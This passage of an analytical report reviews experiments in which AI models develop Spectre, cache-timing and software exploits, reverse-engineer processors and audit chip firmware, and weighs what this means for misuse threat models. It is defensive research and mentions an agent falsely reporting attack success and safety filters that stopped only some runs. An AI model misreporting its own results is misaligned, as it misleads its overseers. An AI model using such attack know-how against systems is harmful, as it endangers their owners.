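A Spectre run counted as a success if the program recovered at least half the bytes of a planted secret. The standard for the cache attack was lower, since the program only had to show a small timing difference between runs where the victim had used the memory and runs where it had not. That difference reveals no secret by itself. The researchers used three of their own machines, with Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and ran each combination ten times.

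| Model | Released | Spectre successes (Intel, AMD, Arm) | Cache attack successes (Intel, AMD, Arm) | Average cost and time, Spectre on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 8, 9, 10 | 8, 7, 7 | $3.01, 351 seconds |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 7 | $2.30, 281 seconds |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 7, 7, 7 | 8, 8, 7 | $1.25, 349 seconds |

The best results were 100 percent for Spectre, by one model on one processor, and 80 percent for the cache attack. Ten runs are too few to rank the models or the processors with much confidence. According to the paper's abstract, one success cost $1.25 and took under four minutes, but in the detailed results $1.25 is listed with an average time of almost six minutes. Qwen3-Coder failed in three of those ten runs, so if failures cost about as much as successes, each success cost about $1.80, which is still trivial for any attacker.

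The price does not include preparation. A human expert had to revise five of the eight Spectre documents for GPT-4o and one of the six for Qwen3-Coder, but none of the five for Claude. Documents written for GPT-4o worked much worse with the other two models. Without documents, no model managed the cache attack, and only GPT-4o succeeded at Spectre, in two of ten runs. Most of the success therefore depended on knowledge the system had drawn from working code.

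The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Qwen3-Coder to attack the Arm processor with Spectre.

| Configuration | Successes in ten runs |
|---|---|
| One agent, all tools, no documents | 0 |
| One agent, all tools, documents | 5 |
| Several agents, ordinary tools only, documents | 1 |
| Several agents, all tools, documents | 7 |

The documents and the measuring tools probably helped. If they had made no difference, gaps as large as 0 versus 5 and 1 versus 7 would each appear only 2 or 3 percent of the time. Only the gap between 5 and 7 isolates the effect of dividing the work, and it could easily be chance.

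Another reason Dipta and colleagues divided the work was that a single agent misjudged its own failures. When its program leaked nothing, it often attributed this to the processor's protections or background noise, stopped too early and wrongly reported success. This mistake is easy to make with a hardware attack because a broken program and a well-protected processor can both result in no leak. A novice relying on the agent might not know how to tell them apart, as an expert would.

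The AI also had an easier task than a real attacker. The instructions described the victim code and stated the secret, so the AI did not have to find anything valuable. Recovering half the bytes of a 32-byte encryption key would still leave 128 bits to guess, far too many to try. When the researchers substituted five other pieces of vulnerable code, success rates ranged from 40 to 80 percent, with five runs each. They think attackers would need "a lot more work" to build real exploits with uGen, and the results support that.

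These models were far behind those of late 2026, so the results probably understate what current models can do, especially without the documents. But both attacks have many published examples, which the models may have seen in training, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could build an attack that has no public code.

### Finding new leaks

In *μRL*, Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025) looked for leaks that nobody had described. They used a small neural network that learns by trial and error, rather than a chatbot-type model. It assembled sequences of up to ten instructions and ran them on a real processor. It earned a reward when the processor discarded a lot of speculative work, and a larger one when planted bytes leaked.

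The researchers ran the system on two Intel desktop processors, with all the operating system's protections against processor flaws turned on. They collected 27 days of data on the older processor and 20 on the newer one. The results included eight classes of transient execution that, to their knowledge, nobody had documented. Three appeared on the older processor and seven on the newer one; two appeared on both.

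These are new ways to start transient execution, which is only one part of an attack. To show that they could be useful, the team read a chosen value from kernel memory, but only after switching off the protection against Meltdown, which would have blocked the read on a normally configured machine. The new triggers could still matter if another defense covers only the known ones.

The researchers also did an important part of the work by hand, picking out the promising sequences, simplifying them and working out the causes. They reported no random search of the same length, so we can't tell how much the learning contributed.

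In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find side channels on iPhones. Their system, SCAgent, looks for information that leaks through services the operating system offers to every app. They explicitly excluded attacks that work directly on the processor's internals, so the study is only indirect evidence about hardware attacks.

The model, Gemini 3 Pro, read system documentation and proposed measurements that an app could make in the background. A second copy of the model checked each proposal, partly by running a quick trial on a phone. Of 80 proposals, 39 passed, and earlier studies of iOS had reported none of them. Most of the rejected proposals revealed too little about what the user was doing, and ten relied on access that iOS does not give background apps.

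The researchers then tested whether an app could use these measurements to tell what the phone's owner was doing. On phones with older versions of iOS, the app identified which of 100 apps the owner had opened 98.1 percent of the time, and which of 100 websites 96.7 percent of the time. The best earlier attack, which researchers had developed partly by hand, scored 94.1 percent for apps and 93.7 percent for websites.

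Much of this improvement came from better statistical analysis. When Xu and colleagues applied their analysis to the measurements from earlier studies, it reached about 98 percent on apps and up to 93.6 percent on websites. The measurements the AI discovered therefore added almost nothing for apps and about three percentage points for websites. They would matter more against a defender who had blocked all the known leaks, because on their own they reached 95.0 percent on apps and 90.1 percent on websites.

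The leaks also remained on a recent version, iOS 26.4.2, where accuracy was 96.5 percent for websites and 82 percent for apps, though the app figure comes from only 100 test recordings. The researchers also submitted a monitoring app, presented as an audio player, to Apple's App Store. Apple approved it, but they never released it.

### Mapping undocumented processors

Before attacking an unfamiliar processor, an expert has to learn how it predicts, how far it runs ahead after a wrong prediction and what traces this leaves. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 questions of this kind, all about properties that affect whether Spectre-type attacks can work. The agents had to design experiments, write and repair the test programs, and interpret the measurements, but they did not mount any attacks.

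All the agents used the model GLM-5.3-Flash. The team tested them on two real processors and one simulated processor, and scored only the questions that had an independent reference answer. Each scored question got five attempts.

| Target | Type | Questions scored | Correct attempts | Questions answered correctly at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C910 | Real processor | 16 | 65 of 80 (81%) | 15 |
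| gem5 | Simulator | 20 | 83 of 100 (83%) | 20 |
| SiFive P550 | Real processor | None | Not scored | Not scored |

On the P550, the agents reached full or partial conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions and reported that they could not settle the other three. This is the most realistic of the tests, because an attacker facing an undocumented processor would have no reference answers either. But without reference answers, the test doesn't show how many of the conclusions are right. If the agents were as accurate as on the C910, about four of the 23 would be wrong.

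In the C910 test, the model could have seen some of the answers in training, because the processor's design is public and other researchers had already measured its behavior. The simulator tests help rule this out, because the researchers changed the simulator's settings and hid them from the agents. In one case, the agents correctly found that a small internal store held 8 entries in one configuration and 16 in another. However, a simulator is usually much less noisy than a real processor.

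A single agent using the same model was right in about 18 percent of attempts, both on the C910 and in the simulator. Dividing the work among five specialized agents raised this to about 70 percent. The rest of the improvement came from a program that checked whether the measurements could distinguish between the possible answers. Without this check, the agents once repeated an ambiguous measurement three times and wrongly concluded that a feature of the simulated processor was turned on. With the check, they made the missing comparison and got the right answer.

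Both the uGen and ProcReverser experiments found that agents accept convenient explanations for unclear measurements. In ProcReverser, an outside check reduced this problem considerably, at least for questions with definite answers. The complete system used about four times as much model input and output as the single agent.

Of the seven experiments, ProcReverser comes closest to the adaptation work that seems to hold hardware attacks back. In the FLIPPYRAM study, the memory-mapping tools often failed when no expert was available to repair them. For ProcReverser, Lyu and colleagues had AI agents do that kind of repair, but on processors rather than memory. The two real processors they used both have the open RISC-V instruction set, and they have not yet tested the system on Intel, AMD or Arm processors.

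### Reading chip designs and firmware

Engineers describe a chip in code before it is made, and an AI can look for mistakes in that code as it would in software. Several experiments involve a root of trust, the component that checks a computer's software as it starts and guards its most sensitive keys. A mistake in the circuits or in the permanent startup code can last as long as a Rowhammer weakness. But these mistakes are usually errors of logic, such as a missing permission check, which an attacker can exploit without relying on physical side effects.

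Some tests come from competitions such as HackTheSilicon, whose organizers plant flaws in public chip designs for contestants to find. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 of these flaws in versions of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, with three runs in each configuration. The models found 83 percent of the flaws when they received a list of differences from the original design, and 75 to 77 percent when they received the altered code and could look up related material.

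The researchers suspected that the models were mainly comparing the altered code with the original. They used an AI to rewrite the text of the designs without changing their behavior, then repeated the tests on two of the configurations. Detection fell to 54 percent with the list of differences and 49 percent with the related material. The share of reported flaws that were real fell from just under 70 percent to about 15 percent, or more than five false alarms for every real flaw.

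The results show that high scores on altered public designs can overstate how well a model would do on an unfamiliar one. Rostami and colleagues go further and conclude that the models rely on comparison instead of reasoning about security. The evidence does not establish this, because the rewriting deliberately added harmless changes to distract the models, and the team did not test how much those changes would distract human experts. The models also still found about half of the flaws.

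MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *MJOLNIR* by using 34 real bugs from the firmware of Caliptra, a root of trust for data center chips. Developers had fixed all of them after the models' training data ended. The agents had no access to the web or to the project's history. The system, Mjolnir, gives several agents a description of what the project needs to protect and has a skeptical reviewer check every finding.

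In one scan with each model, Mjolnir found 10 of the 34 bugs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. The best single agents found 7 and 12, respectively. A single agent with the stronger model thus found slightly more bugs than the whole system with the weaker one, though with one scan each this could be chance. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the auditing agents had spotted 18 of the bugs, but the reviewing stages wrongly dismissed eight of them.

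Mjolnir also found new bugs when it scanned six sets of firmware and hardware code. Some of these scans used a third model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown and relevant to security. The number of distinct bugs is probably smaller, because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same firmware and the count does not remove duplicates. Repeated scans did find different bugs, though. Of 25 issues that appeared across five scans with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16 appeared in only one.

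These bugs include missing safeguards that matter only if the attacker has some further ability, such as physical access to the chip. Experts disagreed about such cases. When more than one reviewer had judged a finding, they agreed only about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers settled the 26 disputed findings themselves and accepted 20 as real. They also had agents write tests to reproduce the bugs, but these ran only on software models of the hardware.

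*HWRE-BENCH* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small circuit as a finished layout, a list of logic gates or a sealed simulation, and asked them to work out what it did and use that knowledge. Of 148 runs with two models, GPT-6.1-sol and DeepSeek-flash, 101 produced a valid result. The table combines runs with slightly different instructions and versions of the circuits.

| Task | Model | Passed, out of valid runs |
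|---|---|---|
| Write tests that expose eight planted defects | GPT-6.1-sol | 19 of 31 |
| The same task | DeepSeek-flash | 3 of 20 |
| Repair the eight defects | DeepSeek-flash | 24 of 34 |
| Write control software for an undocumented device | GPT-6.1-sol | 1 of 2 |
| Write tests for eight bugs, using only a sealed simulation | GPT-6.1-sol | 5 of 14 |

GPT-6.1-sol took about 27 percent more steps when it started from a layout instead of a list of gates, with no clear difference in its success, although the comparison rests on only nine valid runs. In a separate demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 reconstructed a circuit of about 1,900 gates from its layout in under ten minutes. Its version matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The layouts were computer files, whereas someone studying a commercial chip would first have to recover the layout from the chip itself. Commercial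 processors are also vastly larger than these circuits.

Zhou and colleagues found that the AI could pass without understanding the circuit. GPT-6.1-sol spent 33 percent of its steps analyzing the circuit's structure under one set of instructions, but only 2 percent under another, where it instead built a model from the written specification and compared that model with the circuit in simulation. Its success rate was about the same under both.

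### Refusals and gaps in the benchmarks

The provider's safety filters stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on the task of exposing planted defects, or 16 percent. They stopped some runs and allowed others with identical instructions. If Zhou and colleagues had counted the stopped runs as failures, they would have underestimated what the model can do. Crashes and technical faults spoiled another 40 of the 148 runs. The tasks were legitimate audits of the researchers' own designs, so the 16 percent rate is weak evidence of how often the same filters would stop a real attack.

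The safeguards in the uGen experiment are just as hard to judge. Dipta and colleagues got working attack code from all three models by asking for it openly, without trying to bypass the models' restrictions. They mention that some other models would give only an outline.

Existing benchmarks cover little of the work that a Rowhammer or Spectre attacker does. According to the comparison in *HWRE-BENCH*, established hardware benchmarks such as VerilogEval and CVDP test an AI on writing, checking or repairing chip designs. Benchmarks that involve breaking into systems or taking programs apart, such as Cybench and CrackMeBench, use software targets. HWRE-Bench adds reverse engineering of hardware, but it excludes side channels, commercial chips and attempts to defeat a chip's protections. The tasks in uGen and ProcReverser come closer to a benchmark for transient-execution attacks.

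### Which stages the experiments reached

| Experiment | Where the tests ran | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Dipta and colleagues (uGen) | Three of the researchers' own machines | First |
| Tol and colleagues (µRL) | Two real Intel processors | First |
| Xu and colleagues (SCAgent) | The researchers' own iPhones | Second, but for leaks through the operating system |
| Lyu and colleagues (ProcReverser) | Two real processors and a simulator | Mostly preparation for the first |
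| Rostami and colleagues (AttackonCTF) | Design code | None |
| MacDonald and colleagues (Mjolnir) | Firmware and design code, with simulated hardware | None |
| Zhou and colleagues (HWRE-Bench) | Layouts, gate lists and simulations | None |

Two of these judgments are debatable. Tol and colleagues read kernel memory, which would normally belong to the second stage, but they had chosen the value they read and had turned off the relevant protection. The Mjolnir experiment has no stage because the first stage requires an effect on real hardware. Its results may still matter more in practice than recovering a planted secret in a laboratory, because Caliptra and OpenTitan are in products that people use, and an attacker could exploit a logic error in them without the fine timing that Spectre needs.

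None of the experiments reached the third stage. The strongest models in the group, such as GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 4 Argon, worked only on designs and firmware, while the attempts to reproduce Spectre used models from 2024 and 2025. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a current model could adapt a Spectre exploit to someone else's computer.

These experiments provide even less evidence about uplift, because none of the teams gave the same task to people working without AI. Xu and colleagues came closest by comparing SCAgent with attacks that earlier researchers had built, and the AI's own discoveries added at most a few percentage points. The fair comparison for uGen is with someone who downloads the published code and adapts it by hand. Dipta and colleagues did not measure how long that takes, but it might take an expert an afternoon or several weeks, depending on the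 processor.

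## AI-made exploits against real software, firmware and protected chips

The hardware experiments don't show what the strongest models could do with a known flaw, but evidence from 2026 made this much clearer for software. Models now turn many software flaws into working exploits within hours, and one helped a small team get past a protection built into a chip. This evidence applies to Rowhammer and Spectre only to the extent that exploiting them involves similar work.

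### Firefox and operating systems

Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's tests, which used flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times.

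This was easier than attacking a real Firefox user, because the target was a program that imitates the part of the browser that handles web pages, without the sandbox that normally confines it. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox, but the 181 successes don't measure how often it could complete such an attack.

It also succeeded against systems with their defenses turned on. Without help after the first request, it found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, and built an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of an affected file server. It also picked 40 flaws that looked exploitable from a list of 100 publicly known ones in the Linux kernel, and successfully exploited more than half of those 40. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight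 and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is a strong sign that it helps people who lack the skill themselves, although Carlini and colleagues did not measure what the same engineers could have done with ordinary tools.

One of the Linux exploits is especially relevant to Rowhammer. It used a software flaw that let an attacker change single bits of kernel memory within a limited range, and the model turned this into full control of the machine. A Rowhammer attacker who has flipped a bit faces a similar problem. But the software flaw changed the chosen bit reliably, whereas Rowhammer affects only certain weak cells and may crash the machine. The result suggests that models can do some of the work that follows a useful bit flip, but it is not evidence that they can produce one.

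Mythos Preview found several Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Linux's layered defenses kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. It also found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, which could let a customer's virtual machine corrupt the host's memory. It could probably have used this flaw to crash the host, but it could not build a working exploit.

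The barrier between a cloud customer and the host is also where a hardware attack would be most valuable. If models become good at breaking it through software, attackers will have less reason to use Spectre against it. The failures date from April 2026, though, so they are weak evidence of how well the barrier holds against later models.

### Hours instead of weeks

When a company repairs a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. This used to take scarce experts days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do it, using recent repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Windows kernel.

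The models had no internet access. For each flaw, they had to write a program that triggered it, then an exploit that gained something an attacker would want. The Firefox exploits had to read a secret file that the JavaScript engine should not be able to reach, and the Windows exploits had to get from an ordinary account to full control of the system. The researchers checked each success by running the Firefox exploits on both the old and the repaired version, and the Windows exploits on a fresh virtual machine.

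| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Material given to the model | The change to the source code, and both versions of the program | Both versions of the compiled program, an automatic comparison of them, and Microsoft's advisory |
| Flaws triggered by Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

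Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of 25 software flaws in which 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. The comparison is rough because no human experts attempted the same 39 flaws, but the choice of flaws alone can't explain a difference between hours and weeks.

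At these speeds, updates arrive too late. Fixes for the Firefox flaws were visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before the corrected browser came out. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before computers on Microsoft's managed update service received the fix. They note that a real campaign also requires finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, which they did not test. The Firefox tests again used only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser.

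Each Windows exploit gives an ordinary program control of the whole machine, as the best-known Rowhammer exploits do. An attacker with a suitable model can get that control for a few thousand dollars if the victim is late with updates, without knowing what memory the computer contains.

The same speed might also help attackers exploit processor flaws such as Interrupt Injection, if they could work out the attack from the Linux fix instead of waiting two months for the paper. But such a fix may reveal only how the kernel avoids a dangerous situation, not how the processor misbehaves, and Xiao and colleagues did not test any processor flaws.

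### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence in response to skeptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. It treats the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them.

The skeptics were wrong about exploitation. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Of the benchmarks behind the jump, ExploitGym turns off standard protections but ExploitBench leaves them on. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also reports a significant improvement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, mainly on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch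 AI adds that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Serious vulnerabilities recorded among 21 notable organizations in May 2026 were 262 percent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free model use to people searching for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much effort. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

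For known hardware flaws, exploitation matters more than discovery. Rowhammer and Spectre are already public, and the remaining work is getting them to work on particular machines.

### Apple's M5 chip

Apple built a protection called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) into its M5 chip to stop attackers from exploiting errors in how software handles memory. MIE relies on memory tagging, in which the chip labels pieces of memory and blocks any access that carries the wrong label. Calif, a small security firm, got past MIE in about a week. According to Calif, Apple had spent five years developing it.

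Bruce Dang of Calif found the necessary flaws on April 25, 2026. Dion Blazakis joined two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and by May 1 they had a working exploit. It started from an ordinary user account on macOS 26.4.1 and gained full control of the computer. Calif believes it was the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a machine with this protection.

Mythos Preview helped find the two flaws and helped throughout the exploit's development. Calif explains that the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to familiar types. MIE was new, and Calif says that getting past it without human help "can be tricky", so this step depended on the team's expertise. The account credits both Dang and the model with finding the flaws, and it gives no breakdown of the work on the exploit. Calif wanted to see what experts could do with the best models and reports no attempt without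 one, so the case does not show how much time the model saved.

The exploit got around a hardware defense, but the flaws it used were in macOS, not in the M5's circuits, so Apple could fix them in software. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) report in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that the fixes were available in macOS 26.6 by late July. Still, the case is some evidence that a few experts with a strong model can get around protection built into a chip.

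### Server firmware

EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. In 2026 Google and Anthropic each used AI to find the same critical flaw in it. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the flaw affects machines that load their operating system over a network, as companies often do when they set up servers. An attacker who can reach such a machine during this process can crash it, and one who also knows its firmware build can run their own code before the operating system loads.

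Google's AI system found the flaw, but The Hacker News credits Google's engineers with building the attack. In a laboratory, the engineers used the flaw to start an unapproved operating system even though Secure Boot, the check meant to prevent this, was still on. Anthropic used an unreleased research model, which found the flaw by reading the code, without crash reports. The model also wrote a fix and tests, and Anthropic's researchers checked both before sending the fix to the project.

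The table's dates for the code fix and the first vendor update come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The error enters the code |
| May 2026 | Google finds it |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic finds it |
| October 15, 2026 | The project adds the fix to EDK II |
| October 22, 2026 | The project publishes its advisory |
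| November 11 to 13, 2026 | HPE, a server maker, dates its corrected firmware |
| December 2026 | Updates for other machines are still arriving |

The flaw is in code close to the hardware, but it is an ordinary software bug, a miscalculated length. The code would have the same bug on any processor, and corrected firmware removes it completely, whereas no update can completely remove Rowhammer.

Firmware is harder to repair than most software because each manufacturer has to prepare and test an update for each computer model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. AI did little to shorten the wait for a fix in this case. Five months passed between Google's discovery and the fix, and the affected part of EDK II had been without a maintainer since mid-2023.

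Two companies found the flaw within about four months of each other, after people had missed it for 18 years. This is also worrying, because anyone else with a comparable model could probably have found it too. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known real attacks as of December 2, although exploit code was reportedly already public.

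Neither this case nor Calif's involved a flaw in silicon. The Mjolnir and µRL experiments came closer, though µRL did not use a general-purpose model.

### An exploit in criminal hands

On May 11, 2026, Google announced that it had found a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. This one bypassed two-factor authentication, the second step of a login, in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The announcement accompanied Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on how attackers use AI.

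The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group planned to attack many victims at once. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the group's mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with the plan, and that the tool's maker has since fixed the flaw. SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case, but Google said only that AI was "likely" involved. It is unclear whether the exploit ever worked against a victim.

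The choice of target fits what attackers have done without AI. An attacker can use a login bypass in a web tool over the internet, against many victims, without first having access to their machines. One case can't establish a pattern, but this group used AI to get the kind of exploit criminals already wanted.

### How far the comparison holds

In the software tests, the models had several advantages that someone working on hardware may not have, most obviously source code. Mythos Preview did not always need it, though. It exploited 8 of 18 flaws in Firefox, where it had the source code, and 8 of 21 in Windows, where it had only compiled programs, which are much harder to read. The flaws were of different kinds, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

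Missing information about a chip is a bigger problem. A compiled program contains every instruction the computer will carry out, so the flaw is somewhere in the file. Buyers of a processor or memory module get no description of its internal design and have to infer it from measurements. The ProcReverser experiment showed that AI agents can do some of this, but they got a substantial share of the answers wrong. Transient-execution attacks are a partial exception, because much of the work is finding suitable code in the victim's kernel. Linux's source code is public, and these models are good at reading source code.

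Feedback probably matters more than source code. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool shows immediately whether one is real. They sent Mozilla 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all were genuine. Xiao and colleagues set up their Windows machine to crash as soon as a program triggered a memory error. With such clear feedback, an agent can test and correct its attempts many times an hour.

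Success is just as clear on hardware, because a bit has changed or a planted secret has leaked, but failure is much harder to interpret, as the uGen agents' mistakes showed.

Feedback from hardware can also be slow. Mythos Preview took about 12 minutes to trigger its first Firefox flaw, while one complete run of VUSec's attack on Google Cloud took 14.2 hours on average. Fifty consecutive runs on one server would take about a month. An agent could save much of that time by testing most parts of the attack separately, but faster reasoning would not shorten the search through the host's memory.

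More machines would help, and they too are easier to get for software attacks. Anyone can copy a program or a virtual machine as often as their budget allows and start again from a clean copy after each crash. In one part of their study, Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials of each of three models on each of 18 flaws, 2,700 in all. Copying a virtual machine doesn't copy the processor or memory under it, so hardware attacks need more physical machines. For transient execution, getting them is mostly a question of money, since processors of the same generation behave much alike and are easy to buy or rent. Finding matching machines for Rowhammer is harder because the weak memory cells differ between modules, even in laptops of the same model.

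This variety also limits how many computers a finished exploit works on. One Firefox exploit may work on every computer with the same version, because they all run the same program. Software isn't always so uniform. Carlini and colleagues expect that compiling the Linux kernel with different settings would break their exploits, and the EDK II attack has to match the firmware build.

AI could make the variety among targets less of an obstacle if it can adapt an exploit to each one with little effort. For example, an agent might repair tools like those that failed in the FLIPPYRAM study. But it would need a copy of the victim's hardware, or hours on the victim's machine, where failed attempts could cause crashes that someone notices.

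The last advantage is the number of published examples. Carlini and colleagues describe exploit writing as mostly mechanical work that combines well-understood steps, and in a few Linux tests Mythos Preview referred to published explanations of how to exploit the flaw. Rowhammer and Spectre also have a large literature, including public code, so a current model starts with a good deal of information about them. It has fewer examples of how to make an attack work on an unfamiliar machine, and researchers have often needed a new idea to defeat a new defense. Calif found a similar limit with the M5, where the model worked quickly on familiar flaws but needed experts to get past an unfamiliar protection.

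Carlini and colleagues predict that AI will weaken defenses that mainly make an attack tedious more than those that block it outright. If they are right, some Rowhammer defenses in installed memory may be vulnerable, because they rely partly on secrecy. The evidence so far is mixed. Linux has layered defenses of the kind they expect AI to weaken. These stopped Mythos Preview's attacks over the network, but many of its attacks from an ordinary account got past them.

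Among hardware attacks, transient execution on cloud servers is probably where the software results carry over best, because the targets are uniform, the processors are easy to rent, and much of the work is reading public code. The results carry over least to Rowhammer on an unfamiliar computer, because the feedback is slow, each memory module is different, and skill can't guarantee that a bit will flip in a useful place.

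## What the record implies for AI misuse threat models

AI will shorten the delay between the discovery of a hardware flaw and its use only if it removes the obstacles attackers face. The record suggests six causes of the delay: scarce expertise, the variety of machines, unreliable results, mitigations, the need for prior access, and easier alternatives. AI could plausibly reduce several of these, but so far it has made the alternatives even easier.

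### Causes of the delay

AI helps attackers most directly by supplying scarce expertise. In the ProcReverser experiment, agents correctly worked out how a processor behaves internally in about four out of five attempts, and other models now write software exploits in hours instead of weeks. But nobody has compared people with and without AI on a hardware attack. Criminals also seem to have ignored Meltdown and the leaked Canvas exploit, even though both required relatively little skill, so a lack of expertise, while a real obstacle, is probably not the deciding one.

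An attack that works on one computer often has to be adapted for the next, which takes more expertise. An AI agent could plausibly do much of this work, such as repairing a tool that crashes on an unfamiliar processor, though it can't change which memory cells are weak. The evidence for this is indirect, because the ProcReverser agents repaired their own test programs and nobody has published a test in which AI repairs Rowhammer tools.

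AI would probably help less with unreliable results. Researchers already repeat noisy readings and correct the errors, as VUSec did on Google's cloud, so an agent doing the same would add little. A better method can make a large difference, as when GPUThor cut one attack on a graphics card from 21.9 hours to about a minute, but people devised that method. No published experiment shows an AI making a hardware attack more reliable, and the uGen agents often misread their own failures.

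How well a mitigation holds up against attackers using AI depends on whether they need speed or a new idea. Models can quickly turn a published software fix into an exploit for machines that lack the fix, and might do the same for some processor flaws. New defenses are harder for them to get past. The µRL system found undocumented ways to start transient execution with all protections on, but its developers had to turn one off to read kernel memory. Calif's experts still had to work out much of their bypass of Apple's new memory protection themselves.

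AI can help an attacker get onto a machine, for example by writing phishing messages. That access removes one obstacle to a hardware attack, but it also makes possible every other attack that works from inside the machine. In cloud computing, anyone can get the necessary access without AI by renting a virtual machine.

Cheaper alternatives are probably the main cause, and AI has made them cheaper. Mythos Preview has built exploits for about $2,000 each that give an ordinary account full control of the machine, which is also the usual aim of a Rowhammer exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly describes how the company's Astra model found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control. Usable flaws are also plentiful. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found with Mythos Preview were still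 unpatched.

### What better automation would add

FLIPPYRAM, the test that volunteers ran on their own computers, allows a rough estimate of what AI could gain by making existing tools work on more machines. Heckel and colleagues mapped the memory in 45 percent of datasets, and they give the share of those with bit flips as 27.8 percent. Multiplying the two gives the overall result:

0.45 × 0.278 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent.

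If an AI agent could make the mapping step work every time and the second rate stayed the same, the share with bit flips would be 27.8 percent, a little more than twice the measured figure.

This assumes that the machines on which mapping failed are as susceptible as the others, which nobody has tested. The AMD results give some reason to doubt it. AMD machines made up 22 percent of all datasets but 33 percent of those in which mapping failed and no bits flipped (172 of 524), and the tools flipped bits in only 3 of the 224 AMD datasets. With the same tools, a perfect map would therefore probably help less on AMD machines than on others. The starting rate is also too high because it includes flips on unmapped machines. Leaving those out lowers both the starting rate and the total with perfect mapping to about 21 percent.

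Perfect mapping alone could therefore plausibly reach the lower part of the 20 to 40 percent range that the researchers expect from better techniques. Reaching the upper part would also require new attacks, and developing those is closer to research than to fixing existing ones.

A real attack has a third step, turning a flip into control of the machine without the special privileges used in the test. If that step worked on one in five machines with flips (an invented figure), the current tools would succeed on 2.5 percent of machines, and tools with perfect mapping on 5.6 percent. Better automation would roughly double the attacker's chances, but most attempts would still fail.

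### When an attacker would choose hardware

A simple model helps show how big a difference AI would have to make. Suppose an attacker can reach the same goal through hardware or software and chooses the route with the lower cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If a route works one time in five, the attacker needs five attempts on average, so each success costs five times as much as an attempt.

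The numbers in the table are invented. The costs include getting onto the victim's machine, and "five times harder" means the software route costs five times as much for the same chance of success.

| Situation | Hardware route | Software route | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $400,000 ÷ 0.2 = $2 million | $50,000 ÷ 0.5 = $100,000 | Software |
| AI makes hardware ten times cheaper | $40,000 ÷ 0.2 = $200,000 | $100,000 | Software |
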